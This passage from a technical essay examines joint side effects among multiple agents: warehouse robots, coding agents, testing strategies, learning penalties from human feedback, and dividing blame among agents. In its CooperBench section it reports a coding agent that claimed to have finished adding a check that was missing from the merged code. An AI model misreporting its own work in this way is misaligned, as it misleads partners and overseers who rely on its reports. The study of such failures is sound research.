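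The Californian data support one step of the argument, that defaults persist. They do not show how large a peak those defaults would produce in the north-eastern United States, where Zhang expects the winter peaks, because houses there lose heat faster on a cold night than houses in California.

### Coding agents in one repository

Language-model agents now write software, and several can work at once on the same repository, the shared store of a program's code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well two such agents work together, using 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each agent receives one feature to add and can't see the description of the other's. In one task, both agents change the part of a program that prepares images for storage. One makes the images editable there, and the other adds a backup.

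The agents work on separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. When both have finished, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the changes can be merged and all the tests pass. Khatua and colleagues wrote a joint solution for every set of features beforehand, so they knew the features were compatible. They also trained a small model to resolve trivial merge conflicts, such as differences in indentation, so that these would not count as failures.

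Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 per cent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features itself. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

This comparison differs slightly from running each agent alone and then both together, because the single agent has both jobs. A simple calculation suggests that this difference doesn't explain the fall to 25 per cent. If a single agent adds both features half the time, and its success with one is unrelated to its success with the other, then it adds each feature about 71 per cent of the time. Two equally skilled agents that did not interfere with each other would also both succeed about half the time. On that assumption, the fall comes from the way the two sets of changes combine.

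Khatua and colleagues also tested larger groups on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. Some of this drop would occur without any interference, at least if each extra agent adds a feature that has to pass its tests. The two-agent result implies that each feature passes about 83 per cent of the time, and at that rate three features would all pass 57 per cent of the time and four 47 per cent. The actual rates were lower. With so few tasks, the gap for three agents could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the 17-point gap with four.

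#### What messages changed

Being able to communicate did not raise pairs' success rate by a statistically significant amount compared with pairs that could not, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages.

Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts, which happen when two changes to the same lines cannot be combined. Conflicts occurred in 29.4 per cent of runs where an agent's first message contained a plan, compared with 51.5 per cent of the others. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines, but that was often not enough to complete the task. In one failed task, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed which values their code should use.

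Together, these results are a little worrying for anyone who relies on merge conflicts as a warning. If conflicts become rarer but the success rate stays the same, more of the failures must follow clean merges. Incompatible code that merges cleanly can go unnoticed until a test fails or a user complains, because there is no conflict to stop the work until somebody deals with it.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as though that work did not exist. In 32 per cent, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in the other 26 per cent communication broke down in some other way, for example when an agent never answered a direct question. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at specific lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged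 code. Its partner could not have found out, because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code.

#### How far the coding agents fit the definition

Most of these are failures of teamwork. Each agent is trying to get its own feature working in the merged program, so a bad merge means that at least one of them has failed at its own task. A joint side effect would have to harm something outside both tasks, such as a third feature that another team maintains. CooperBench tests only the features the agents had to add, so a change that broke a third feature could still count as a success.

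*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) reports a separate test that did measure harm to outsiders. The test used one model and tasks where the obvious edit does damage. The share of helpful edits that harmed an absent team fell from 43.9 to 20.7 per cent when the agents received feedback showing which edit had caused damage.

Coding agents also know that they have partners, and a CooperBench agent can ask its partner what it is doing. It lacks less information than the warehouse robots do, but it can't see its partner's code and may misjudge how their changes will combine. It is more like a robot that knows the other robots' schedules but not whether anyone uses the corridor.

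Another difference is that agents deployed together often run on the same model. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed a group of language-model agents for two weeks. Four agents shared one chat server and ran on Kimi K2.5, while the two on another server ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Such agents have separate owners, instructions and memories, but they were not trained independently.

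In CooperBench, the most common cause of failure was that agents ignored their partners' work even after being told about it. This suggests that two copies of one model may not predict each other well, even though each could work out what it would do in the other's place. Copies may also be more likely to interfere with each other's work, because two agents that would choose the same function as the place for a change will both edit it.

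The seven cars in the road test were also copies, and thermostats that follow the same factory schedule are in effect copies too. Copies can still cause joint side effects under the definition, provided that their makers designed and tested them one at a time, but their actions are more likely to coincide. Suppose each of the three warehouse robots is in the corridor with a large shelf a tenth of the time. If they followed the same timetable, all three could be there together 10 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent.

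## Finding joint side effects and putting a penalty on them

An evaluator can look for joint side effects in four stages: run each agent alone, run pairs and small groups, run the full fleet, and keep observing after launch. The solo runs are the baseline for the later stages. Pairs come next because they are the smallest groups that can do joint harm, and a harm is easier to trace to its cause with two agents than with twenty. Running the full fleet then shows how often the harm occurs in normal work. Observation after launch can catch conditions the tests left out, such as a new floor plan or a night shift.

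Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, applied a strict version of the first two stages to the parts of a single agent. They studied language-model agents whose memory, instructions and tools change with experience, and tested whether changes that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For each pair of changes, they ran the agent with neither change, with each one alone, and with both. They found 43 failures, counting only cases where the first three set-ups were safe and the last was not. They also tested sets of three changes, which require eight set-ups each, and found 18 failures in which every single change and every pair had been safe.

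The same design works for robots. Three large shelves in the corridor would not count as a three-robot harm, because two are enough to block it. A floor that sags only under three loaded robots would count, and testing the robots in pairs could not reveal it.

### Choosing which groups to run

Twenty agents form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million groups of all sizes, so the evaluator has to choose which groups to test. The list is much shorter if some agents are interchangeable. Twenty robots of three models form only 6 kinds of pair and 10 kinds of triple, provided that robots of the same model also carry the same loads along the same routes.

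The evaluator can also skip agents that cannot do harm together. Choudhury and colleagues assume that a map of which agents interact is available from the start. In their sparser experiments, each agent was linked to at most two others, and the links formed no loops. Twenty agents connected this way have 19 links, so the evaluator would test 19 pairs instead of 190. But somebody has to draw the map before knowing what the harm is. Routes recorded in solo runs are a useful guide, but two robots that never meet may still overload the same power circuit.

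Software testers face a similar problem with settings that interact, and one of their methods is combinatorial interaction testing. It is based on studies by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found that one or two parameters cause most software failures and that combinations of three or more cause progressively fewer (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016). For one web server, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value caused roughly 40 per cent of failures, two values together caused another 30 per cent, and three or fewer caused almost 90 per cent in total.

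If only a few settings matter at a time, a tester needs to cover just the combinations within each small group of settings. Each run covers many of these combinations, and a set of runs that covers them all is called a covering array. NIST advises that covering all combinations of four to six settings can give very strong assurance.

If each of the twenty robots can carry either a large or a small shelf, there are over a million ways to load the fleet, but eight runs can cover all four combinations of shelf sizes for every pair of robots. Every robot carries a large shelf in the first run and in three of the other seven, with a different set of three for each robot. There are 35 ways to choose three runs from seven, enough for twenty robots. Any two robots both have large shelves in the first run. Because their sets of three differ, each has a large shelf in some run where the other has a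 small one. At most seven runs include a large shelf for either robot, so both have small shelves in at least one run.

This design can miss joint harm that depends on timing. Two robots with large shelves in the same run do no joint harm if one uses the corridor at nine and the other at noon, so the evaluator also has to vary their timing or make them arrive together. A harmful run also doesn't show which robots were responsible, especially the first run, in which all twenty have large shelves. The evaluator would have to repeat it with fewer and fewer robots until the harm disappears.

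It is also unclear whether NIST's finding holds for groups of agents. Zhang and colleagues' results are mixed. On one benchmark, 14.0 per cent of eligible pairs and 10.9 per cent of eligible triples failed, so three-way failures were not much rarer. On another, the rates were 1.5 per cent for pairs and 0.5 per cent for triples.

When a planned set of runs is impractical, the evaluator can measure what the existing runs cover. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes ways to do this for any set of software tests. For the warehouse, the evaluator could use the fleet's logs to count how many of the 190 pairs have been in the corridor together with large shelves. If the count is 40, a clean record is evidence about those 40 pairs but provides little evidence about the other 150, unless the robots are interchangeable.

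### Why a small pilot misleads

Operators often try out a few robots before buying the rest. Such a pilot can miss a joint side effect almost entirely, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of robots. If an operator tries out two robots from a planned fleet of twenty, the pilot includes only one of the fleet's 190 possible pairs.

Suppose each robot is in the corridor with a large shelf 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With n robots, the chance that at least two are there at a given moment is

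1 − 0.9ⁿ − n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

If an event has probability p at each check and the checks are independent, the chance of missing it in all m checks is (1 − p)ᵐ. The last column gives the smallest m that brings this chance down to 5 per cent or less.

| Robots | Chance of two or more large shelves in the corridor | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
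| 5 | 8% | 36 |
| 10 | 26% | 10 |
| 20 | 61% | 4 |

An operator who checks a two-robot pilot fifty times will probably see no blockage, and may then deploy a fleet that blocks the corridor most of the time. A harm that requires three shelves never occurs with two robots, but occurs 0.9 per cent of the time with five and 32 per cent with twenty.

The real figures could be higher or lower. If the robots share a timetable, even a small pilot may reveal the problem quickly. But the harm may require a person as well as two shelves. If someone wants to pass at one moment in ten, the two-robot figure falls to 0.1 per cent and the number of checks rises to 2,995. In that case, a pilot at night in an empty building would never detect the harm.

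An evaluator who already suspects a harm can test for it directly. Sending two robots carrying large shelves into the corridor and asking somebody to walk through takes one run instead of 299. But staged tests only cover situations that someone has thought of, so the evaluator still needs long runs of the full fleet to find other harms.

### Observing the fleet after launch

After launch, the side-effect monitor in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's design calculates the joint penalty from features of the environment that the robots can change, such as the positions and sizes of shelves. It ignores features that no robot can change, such as ocean currents around underwater robots. The monitor is one half of a central program. If the penalty exceeds a tolerance set by the operator, the other half divides it among the robots. Rustagi and Saisubramanian set the tolerance to zero in their experiments,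 so the program divided every penalty.

The monitor must already have a model of the side effects, either from its designers or from human feedback. It can therefore count how often shelves block the corridor, but it can't discover that the robots also keep the cleaners from reaching a cupboard. The operator needs other ways to find new harms, such as inspections and a place for people to complain.

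A monitor may not need to check every action. Zhang and colleagues built one for their agents that keeps a list of combinations likely to interact and checks a combination only when all its parts are in use. On the benchmark where 22 of 157 pairs had failed, checking every action left 1 failure and added about 104 seconds to each task. The selective monitor checked about a third of the actions, left 2 failures and added about 33 seconds. A language model helped compile the list, so the monitor would not check an interaction that the model overlooked.

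Adding a twenty-first robot creates 20 new pairs and 190 new triples. These are the ones to test first, since the older groups have already been tested. Changing a robot's policy also creates new combinations, just as replacing the robot would.

A clean record after launch is also only limited evidence that harm is rare. If n independent checks have found no harm, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harm is below roughly 3/n. After a hundred clean checks, shelves could still be blocking a corridor 3 per cent of the time.

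### Learning the penalty from people

A monitor without a model of the harm has to get one from people. In the method of Choudhury and colleagues, a simulator presents a joint state and a joint action, such as two neighbouring robots both pushing boxes, and a person approves or disapproves. Disapproved actions get a fixed positive penalty, and approved actions get no penalty. A random forest trained on these judgements then predicts the penalty for situations the person never saw. The forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a random part of the data.

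Choudhury and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the questions. With random queries, the simulator draws joint states and actions at random, without repeats. With trajectories, the person sees records of the agents at work, in which each agent mostly follows its naive policy but occasionally takes a random action.

In the box-pushing simulation with five robots, random queries did clearly better as the number of questions grew, while the results with trajectories went up and down. With random queries, the robots ended up with about as few side effects as robots trained on perfect feedback. In the painting simulation, also with five robots, random queries were better at first, but with more questions both methods halved the side effects.

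Samples taken from trajectories are biased for two reasons. Successive moments in one trip are nearly identical, so a hundred questions about that trip yield much less information than a hundred questions about unrelated moments. The trips also stay close to the naive policies, so once the robots change their routes to avoid the harm, they enter combinations of states for which the random forest has no nearby examples. In the warehouse, for example, a person who had watched only trips through the corridor would have given no opinion on two large shelves beside the loading door.

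This bias seems to matter less for a single agent. When Saisubramanian and colleagues let one robot explore only near its naive policy, it often learned enough to avoid most of the harm. Several robots have far more joint states to cover. Five box-pushing robots with 50 states each have over 300 million, though a subgroup of two has only 2,500.

Random queries have drawbacks too. If each of three robots is in the corridor with a large shelf in a tenth of its possible states, only 2.8 per cent of random joint states have two or more large shelves there, so 500 questions would produce about 14 disapprovals. People may also find the questions hard to answer because, as Saisubramanian and colleagues note, an isolated action doesn't show what the agent is doing overall. Mixing the two methods might work best, with trajectories for common situations and random queries for the rest, though Choudhury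 and colleagues didn't test this.

The study also assumed that the feedback contained no errors. Even a small error rate could matter a lot when harm is rare. Suppose a person answers 1,000 random questions, 28 of them about harmful situations, and misjudges 5 per cent of the harmful situations and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The person correctly disapproves of about 27 harmful situations and mistakenly disapproves of about 49 harmless ones, so nearly two thirds of the disapprovals are wrong. A random forest can average out scattered mistakes if it has enough data, but it can't correct for a person who consistently overlooks the same harm.

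Besides approval, Saisubramanian and colleagues tested corrections as a form of feedback, where a person watches the agent, stops it before an unacceptable action and names a better one. Corrections took few samples but needed constant supervision. In another version, a person demonstrated the whole task, and the agent treated every difference between the demonstration and its own policy as a sign of harm.

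Learning from corrections or demonstrations becomes harder with several agents. If two robots are about to block a corridor, a person could prevent it by stopping either one, and a program that learned only from that correction might conclude that the other robot had done nothing wrong. A demonstration would need one person to control the whole fleet, or several people who could coordinate better than the robots do.

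### Choosing a form for the penalty

Once people have identified a harmful combination, the operator has to decide how the penalty depends on the number of agents involved. A threshold penalty is zero up to some number of agents and constant above it. Choudhury and colleagues instead add up a separate penalty for each subgroup. Rustagi and Saisubramanian use a penalty proportional to log(αN + 1) for N robots.

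The table compares these forms for the corridor, each scaled so that two large shelves incur a penalty of 10. The subgroups are pairs, α is 1, and the last column applies the logarithm only to shelves beyond the first.

| Large shelves in the corridor | Threshold | Sum over pairs | Logarithm | Logarithm beyond the first shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
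| 3 | 10 | 30 | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 450 | 21.8 | 33.2 |

The threshold penalty suits a corridor that is either open or blocked, but it doesn't fall when the number of shelves drops from ten to two, even if the corridor would then clear sooner. Summing the penalty over pairs suits noise between neighbouring rooms, where each noisy pair disturbs different people, but it greatly exaggerates the harm of ten shelves in one corridor. The sum is easier to compute because each subgroup can track its own penalty.

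The logarithmic penalty levels off, but it is large even for a single robot. In the table, the first shelf adds 6.3 and the second only 3.7, although it is the second that blocks the way. A robot alone in the corridor would therefore have a reason to take a detour that helps nobody. Counting only the shelves beyond the first removes this problem, and the penalty still levels off. If one shelf is a slight nuisance because people have to squeeze past it, the operator could add a small separate penalty for it.

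The numbers are somewhat arbitrary. Choudhury and colleagues could choose theirs for a simulation, but a real operator has no obvious way to decide that one harm is twice as bad as another. In *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) avoid this problem for a single agent by asking people only for categories, such as mild or severe. The operator then sets a limit for each category, for example that at most 5 per cent of trips may be mildly harmful and 1 per cent severely harmful. Setting these limits also takes judgement, but they are probably easier to choose and to explain to the people affected.

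### Harm that builds up over time

Each penalty in the table depends on a single moment, so the penalties would be the same whether the robots delayed ten people once each or one person ten times, though the second is probably worse.

Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues study harm of this kind for a single agent in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*. In their main example, people tolerate a self-driving car that occasionally drives fast through a puddle, but not one that does so often. The car's state does not include a count of earlier splashes, so the harm is non-Markovian, meaning it depends on the history as well as the current state and action. Such a harm does not always split into a penalty for each step. If the first three splashes are harmless and the fourth is not, no fixed penalty per splash gives the right total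 for both three splashes and four.

Their method learns a finite state controller from complete trips that people have labelled by severity. The controller moves between a limited number of internal states during a trip and predicts the severity when the trip ends. Its states can serve as a rough memory, for instance of how many splashes there have been. The designer has to list the features it can respond to, such as puddles, pedestrians and high speed. Low and colleagues instead use a recurrent neural network, which processes the trip step by step and estimates the probability of each severity category. The network doesn't need a list of features, but how it reaches its estimates is harder to inspect.

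Neither method covers joint harm as it stands. If ten robots each delay the same person once, each robot's record contains only one delay, so the controller would have to track the whole fleet. Both methods also need a label for each complete trip, which doesn't help with a floor that cracks months later. To detect that kind of damage, the operator would have to inspect the floor at intervals and compare its wear with that of a similar floor the fleet doesn't use.

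### Signs that the search has failed

A simulator may lack the same variable as the agents, especially if its designers built it from the agents' models. A simulated warehouse without people will show no harm at any fleet size. One sign of a missing variable is that people give conflicting answers about situations that look identical in the simulator. Mistakes also produce conflicting answers, but those conflicts should be scattered, whereas conflicts from a missing variable tend to follow a pattern. If people approve of two shelves in the corridor in the morning and object to them at noon, the simulator is probably missing the lunchtime crowd.

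The harm may also fall on people who are never asked about it. A warehouse manager who answers all the questions may not know that cleaners use the corridor at night. Complaints can reveal the problem, but people often adapt without complaining. If they start taking another route, a penalty based on the number of people waiting will fall, even though the robots have effectively taken over the corridor. The operator can detect this by counting how many people use the corridor before and after launch.

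Sometimes the harm moves after the robots change their policies. The penalty in the corridor falls, but people at the loading door, where the robots now wait, begin to complain. This can happen when the feedback covered only the old routes, so the evaluator has to repeat the group tests with the new policies.

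## Dividing the joint penalty among the agents

The side-effect monitor gives one penalty for the whole group. Suppose robots 1 and 2 carry large shelves through the corridor while robot 3 carries a small one, so the joint penalty is 10. If every robot receives that 10, robot 3 has as much reason to change its route as the other two, although its shelf isn't in anyone's way. Credit assignment is the task of turning a joint reward or penalty into individual ones.

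A robot could work out its own part in the joint penalty by trying both routes many times and comparing the average penalties, but this would be slow. Suppose, as before, that each robot independently has a large shelf in the corridor a tenth of the time. When robot 1 takes a large shelf through the corridor, there is an 18 per cent chance that exactly one other large shelf is there, in which case the joint penalty rises by 10, and a 1 per cent chance that two are, in which case it rises by 5. Taking the corridor therefore raises the joint penalty by 1.85 on average.

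Now suppose the warehouse has nine more corridors, each blocked 30 per cent of the time at a penalty of 10, and the monitor reports the total penalty. With one reading per trip, robot 1 would need about 460 trips by each route to estimate that 1.85 with a standard error of half its size. If each reading contained only the penalty added by robot 1's shelf, the robot would need about 18 trips through the corridor for the same precision.

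The agents' shares should add up to the joint penalty, so that the harm is counted exactly once. A robot that could not have helped prevent the harm should get no penalty, and a computer should be able to calculate the division for hundreds of robots. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) calls a division efficient if the shares add up to the total, invariant if an agent that makes no difference to any subgroup gets a share of zero, and symmetric if agents that contribute equally get equal shares.

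### Equal division and difference rewards

Equal division charges each of n robots

R(s) / n,

where R(s) is the joint penalty in the joint state s. In the example, each robot pays 3.33. The shares add up and cost almost nothing to compute, but robot 3 pays as much as the robots blocking the way. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, point out that agents with a shared reward cannot measure their own contributions, and that the group may settle on a poor joint policy as a result.

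A difference reward compares what happened with what would have happened without the agent. Written as a penalty, robot i's share is

Dᵢ(s) = R(s) − R(s without i).

Without robot 1, only one large shelf would be in the corridor and the joint penalty would be 0 instead of 10, so robot 1 is assigned a penalty of 10. Robot 2 is also assigned 10, for the same reason. Without robot 3, the joint penalty would still be 10, so robot 3 is assigned 0.

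The subtracted term does not depend on robot i's behaviour. If robot i changes its behaviour and the others don't, its charge therefore changes by exactly as much as the joint penalty, so it can never lower its charge by making things worse for the group. The subtraction also removes noise, as *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) explains. Penalties from the nine other corridors appear in both terms and cancel, which reduces the number of trips from 460 to 18.

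The shares of 10, 10 and 0 add up to 20, twice the actual penalty, because either of the first two robots could have prevented all of it. The total can also be too low. With a threshold penalty and three large shelves, removing any one robot leaves the corridor blocked, so each robot's share is 0.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found both errors in a simulation with four agents. At every step, the group earned a reward if at least m agents chose the lower of two levels, but all four always chose the upper one. The researchers scored each agent by how much it could have improved the result on its own, which is close to a difference reward. The scores added up to more than the whole loss when one agent switching was enough to earn the reward, and every score was zero when two had to switch.

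Another difficulty is deciding what "without robot 1" means. In many applications the program replaces the agent's action with a default one, and *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) warns that the choice of default can be problematic. If robot 1's default were to stand still, its shelf would remain in the corridor and its blame would be zero. One remedy is to average over the actions the agent's current policy might take. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) instead draws the default at random from the agent's past actions. The corridor example needs no default action, because the monitor can leave robot 1's shelf out of the count.

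### The Shapley value

The Shapley value averages an agent's effect over every group it might have joined. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. Let v(S) be the penalty that a group S would cause by itself. Robot i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every group S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of robots in S.

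An equivalent method is to add the robots one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each one raises the penalty when it is added. Three robots can be added in six orders. Robot 1 raises the penalty by 10 in the three orders where it comes after robot 2 and by 0 in the other three, so its share is 30/6, or 5. Robot 2's share is also 5, and robot 3's is 0 because it never changes the penalty.

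These shares add up to 10, and robot 3 gets none of the penalty. In the version of this problem that Triantafyllou and colleagues study, the Shapley value is the only rule that is efficient and symmetric and that bases an agent's blame only on its marginal contributions, assigning more blame for larger ones.

Shapley shares can still give an agent a bad incentive. Suppose robots 1 and 2 are blocking the corridor at a penalty of 10. Robot 1 could instead use a side door, where its shelf would cause a penalty of 9 whatever robot 2 did. The total penalty would fall to 9, but robot 1's share would rise from 5 to 9 because it alone would be responsible. A robot minimising its own share would therefore stay in the corridor.

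Every other rule with the same three properties has this problem. In the corridor the two robots contribute equally, so a symmetric and efficient rule charges them 5 each. At the side door robot 2 makes no difference, so an invariant rule charges it nothing, and if the rule is also efficient it must charge robot 1 all 9. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that in general no rule can be efficient, symmetric and invariant and also guarantee that an agent's blame never rises when it improves the group's result. Difference rewards keep this guarantee, since robot 1's charge falls from 10 to 9, but the charges need not add up to the total.

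### How RECON assigns blame

Rustagi and Saisubramanian use their own rule, RECON (Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors). It is also based on hypothetical changes to one agent at a time, but it restricts what may change.

The restriction depends on dividing the features of a state into local and global ones. Local features, such as a robot's position, belong to one robot and affect its task. Global features describe the shared environment. They are dynamic if the robots can change them and static otherwise. The monitor's joint penalty depends only on the dynamic features, such as the size of a shelf that a robot is moving.

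A counterfactual neighbour of a joint state is a state that differs from it only in dynamic global features. For each robot, RECON considers the neighbours that differ in features the robot controls and that the system could reach. In the warehouse, the neighbours for robot 1 are states where it is in the same place in the corridor but carries a small shelf or none.

The first blame equation gives each robot an intermediate score:

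bᵢ(s) = ½ × [ R* + ε + R(s) − min R(s′) ].

Here R* is the highest joint penalty possible, the minimum is over robot i's counterfactual neighbours s′, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last two terms measure how much robot i could have reduced the penalty. The second equation scales the scores so that the shares add up to the joint penalty:

Bᵢ(s) = R(s) × bᵢ(s) / [ b₁(s) + … + bₙ(s) ].

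In the example, R* is 15, the penalty when all three robots carry large shelves. Robot 1 could have lowered the penalty from 10 to 0 by carrying a small shelf, so its score is ½ × (15 + 10) = 12.5, ignoring ε. Robot 2 has the same score. Robot 3 could not have lowered the penalty, so its score is ½ × 15 = 7.5. The scores add up to 32.5, so robots 1 and 2 each receive 10 × 12.5/32.5 = 3.85 of the penalty and robot 3 receives 10 × 7.5/32.5 = 2.31.

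| Rule | Robot 1 (large shelf) | Robot 2 (large shelf) | Robot 3 (small shelf) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Difference rewards | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| RECON | 3.85 | 3.85 | 2.31 | 10 |

The full algorithm sets every robot's local penalty to zero and calculates the joint penalty for the naive policies. If that penalty is within the operator's tolerance, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it computes each robot's blame in every joint state, copies the blame into that robot's local penalty function, and returns the functions to the robots for replanning.

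The choice of counterfactual is somewhat questionable because it changes the size of the shelf a robot carries. Each robot has a particular shelf to deliver and can't swap it for a smaller one, though it can change its route or timing. Rustagi and Saisubramanian argue that moving the robot elsewhere would give no information about the harm from several large shelves. But suppose robot 2 has another route and robot 1 does not. Changing the shelf sizes makes them equally responsible, even though only robot 2 could have helped without abandoning its task.

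### Why robot 3 pays

Robot 3 gets a share of the penalty because of the R* in the first equation. Rustagi and Saisubramanian add R* to keep the shares from being negative or larger than the joint penalty, but it also gives every robot a large starting score, whatever the robot did.

Let dᵢ be the amount by which robot i could have reduced the penalty, and D the sum of these amounts. If we ignore ε, RECON's rule divides a fraction nR*/(nR* + D) of the penalty equally and the rest in proportion to dᵢ. In the example, d is 10, 10 and 0, so 45/65 of the penalty, or 69 per cent, is divided equally. Ding and colleagues mix the two kinds of share deliberately, dividing half the reward equally to keep training stable and half by Shapley value. Their formula would give 4.17, 4.17 and 1.67 here, quite close to RECON. Unlike their fixed half, RECON's equal part grows with the number of robots.

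Suppose there are 25 robots, only two of which are blocking the corridor, and the corridor has room for only three shelves, so R* is still 15. The equal part is now 95 per cent of the penalty. The two robots responsible receive a penalty of 0.63 each, and the 23 bystanders receive 0.38 each, which together is 87 per cent of the total.

Whether it matters that the shares are small depends on how the operator uses them. Rustagi and Saisubramanian rank the robots by blame and let those at the top replan, so only the order counts, and Robot 3 is still last. Small shares also do no harm under a lexicographic ordering, because each robot chooses the policy with the lowest local penalty among those that are good enough at its task, and dividing all its penalties by ten would not change that choice. They would matter if the robot added the penalty to its task reward, since a penalty of 0.63 might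 be too small to justify a detour.

Robot 3's penalty can also mislead it if it does replan. Suppose robots 1 and 2 block the corridor whatever robot 3 does. In that joint state, robot 3 has the same score wherever it is, so a complete record would contain a penalty of 2.31 for both the detour and the corridor. Robot 3 would then have no reason to prefer either route, except that a longer trip incurs more penalties. But if the record covers only the naive policies, the detour still has its initial penalty of zero, so robot 3 will take it whenever its task allows, without making anyone better off.

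One could remove the constant by counting what each robot did among its alternatives, so that dᵢ is never negative, and giving the robot a penalty of R(s) × dᵢ/D. This gives 5, 5 and 0 in the example. It fails when D is zero, as happens with three large shelves and a threshold penalty, because no robot could have reduced the penalty alone. RECON still assigns penalties in that case, but with three robots blocking the corridor and seven elsewhere, it gives all ten a penalty of 1 and so doesn't separate the blockers from the rest. The Shapley value gives the three blockers 3.33 each and the others 0. The problem didn't arise in the simulations because their logarithmic penalty falls a little with each robot that leaves.

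### One local state with several blame values

A robot's blame depends on where all the robots are, but the local penalty it plans with depends only on its own state. When robot 1 has a large shelf in the corridor, its local state is the same wherever the other robots are, but its blame is 0 if no other large shelf is present, 3.85 if there is one other, and 5 if there are two. RECON's third equation sets the local penalty equal to the blame for every joint state, which is impossible when the values differ. A program that followed the equation literally would go through the joint states in some order and keep the last value for each local state.

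Averaging seems more sensible than keeping the largest value, 5, which would treat a rare coincidence as normal. If the other robots are each there a tenth of the time, the average blame is 0.18 × 3.85 + 0.01 × 5, or about 0.74. The average Shapley share is 0.95. The average difference reward is 1.85, which is exactly how much robot 1 raises the expected joint penalty. So when one robot replans and the rest keep their policies, the difference reward most accurately measures the penalty that robot adds by using the corridor, even though the robots' difference rewards don't add up to the joint penalty.

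The blame values cover only the naive policies, so they have the same gap as feedback collected from the robots' usual trips. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore use supervised learning to predict a robot's local penalty from a few features, with the original blame values as training examples. In the warehouse, the features are the size of the shelf, the stage of the delivery, and whether the robot is in a narrow corridor.

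This also resolves the conflicting values, at least if the program minimises squared error, because its best prediction for identical inputs is then the average of those values. It lets a robot apply what it learned in one corridor to another it has never used, too. But the program can't distinguish a corridor full of people from one that is always empty, because the features don't include the location or the people.

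In a second version, the training examples also include the counterfactual neighbours. Robot 3 never carried a large shelf in the example, but the program can learn from an imagined state in which it does, with a penalty of 15 and a share of 5 for each robot. These neighbours change the shelves but not the robots' positions, so the program learns nothing from them about places the robots haven't visited.

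The averages also go out of date because they reflect how often the other robots used the corridor under their naive policies. Suppose all three robots learn that the penalty for a large shelf in the corridor is 0.74, and all three take the detour. One robot could now use the empty corridor without harming anyone, but its local penalty would still be 0.74. Running RECON again would correct this but might overcorrect. With nobody in the corridor, every robot's blame would be zero, so all three could return at the same time. Rustagi and Saisubramanian use generalisation partly to avoid such repeated runs, which they think require too much computation for large groups.

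Symmetry contributes to the problem. Only one of robots 1 and 2 has to leave the corridor, but a rule that treats equal robots equally will never make one move and let the other stay. Something has to break the tie, such as letting only some of the robots replan.

### Whether the Shapley value is too expensive

Rustagi and Saisubramanian compare seven credit assignment methods by whether each can handle a few hundred agents, lets the agents plan separately, works for different kinds of agents, and can use hypothetical changes specific to the side effect. Only RECON meets all four criteria. The Shapley value can't handle that many agents or use such changes.

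The objection to its cost is correct for the general formula. A hundred robots form 2¹⁰⁰ groups, about 10³⁰, and no computer could evaluate them all. But the penalty in the paper's own experiments doesn't require it. That penalty adds up one logarithmic term for each feature value, such as a large shelf, with a weight β for how much the value matters. Within each term, the N robots with that value are interchangeable and the others have no effect. By symmetry, each of the N robots pays an equal part of the term:

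β log(αN + 1) / N.

Shapley values add across penalties, so computing a robot's full share takes one division for each of its feature values. For example, three large shelves incur 12.6 under the logarithmic penalty in the earlier table, so each robot's share is 4.2. This method is exact and takes less work than RECON. The penalties of Choudhury and colleagues are just as easy to divide when the subgroups are pairs, since each robot's share is half the total penalty of the pairs it belongs to.

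These are examples of a more general way to reduce the computation. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) cites a proof by Conitzer and Sandholm that the Shapley value can be computed efficiently when the group's value splits into suitable parts. *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (Kiang, 2026) discusses groups with only a few types of member, where a coalition's value depends only on how many of each type it contains. The UN Security Council has five permanent members and ten others, so its 32,767 possible coalitions reduce to 65 cases. For a hundred robots split roughly equally among three types, about 40,000 cases remain.

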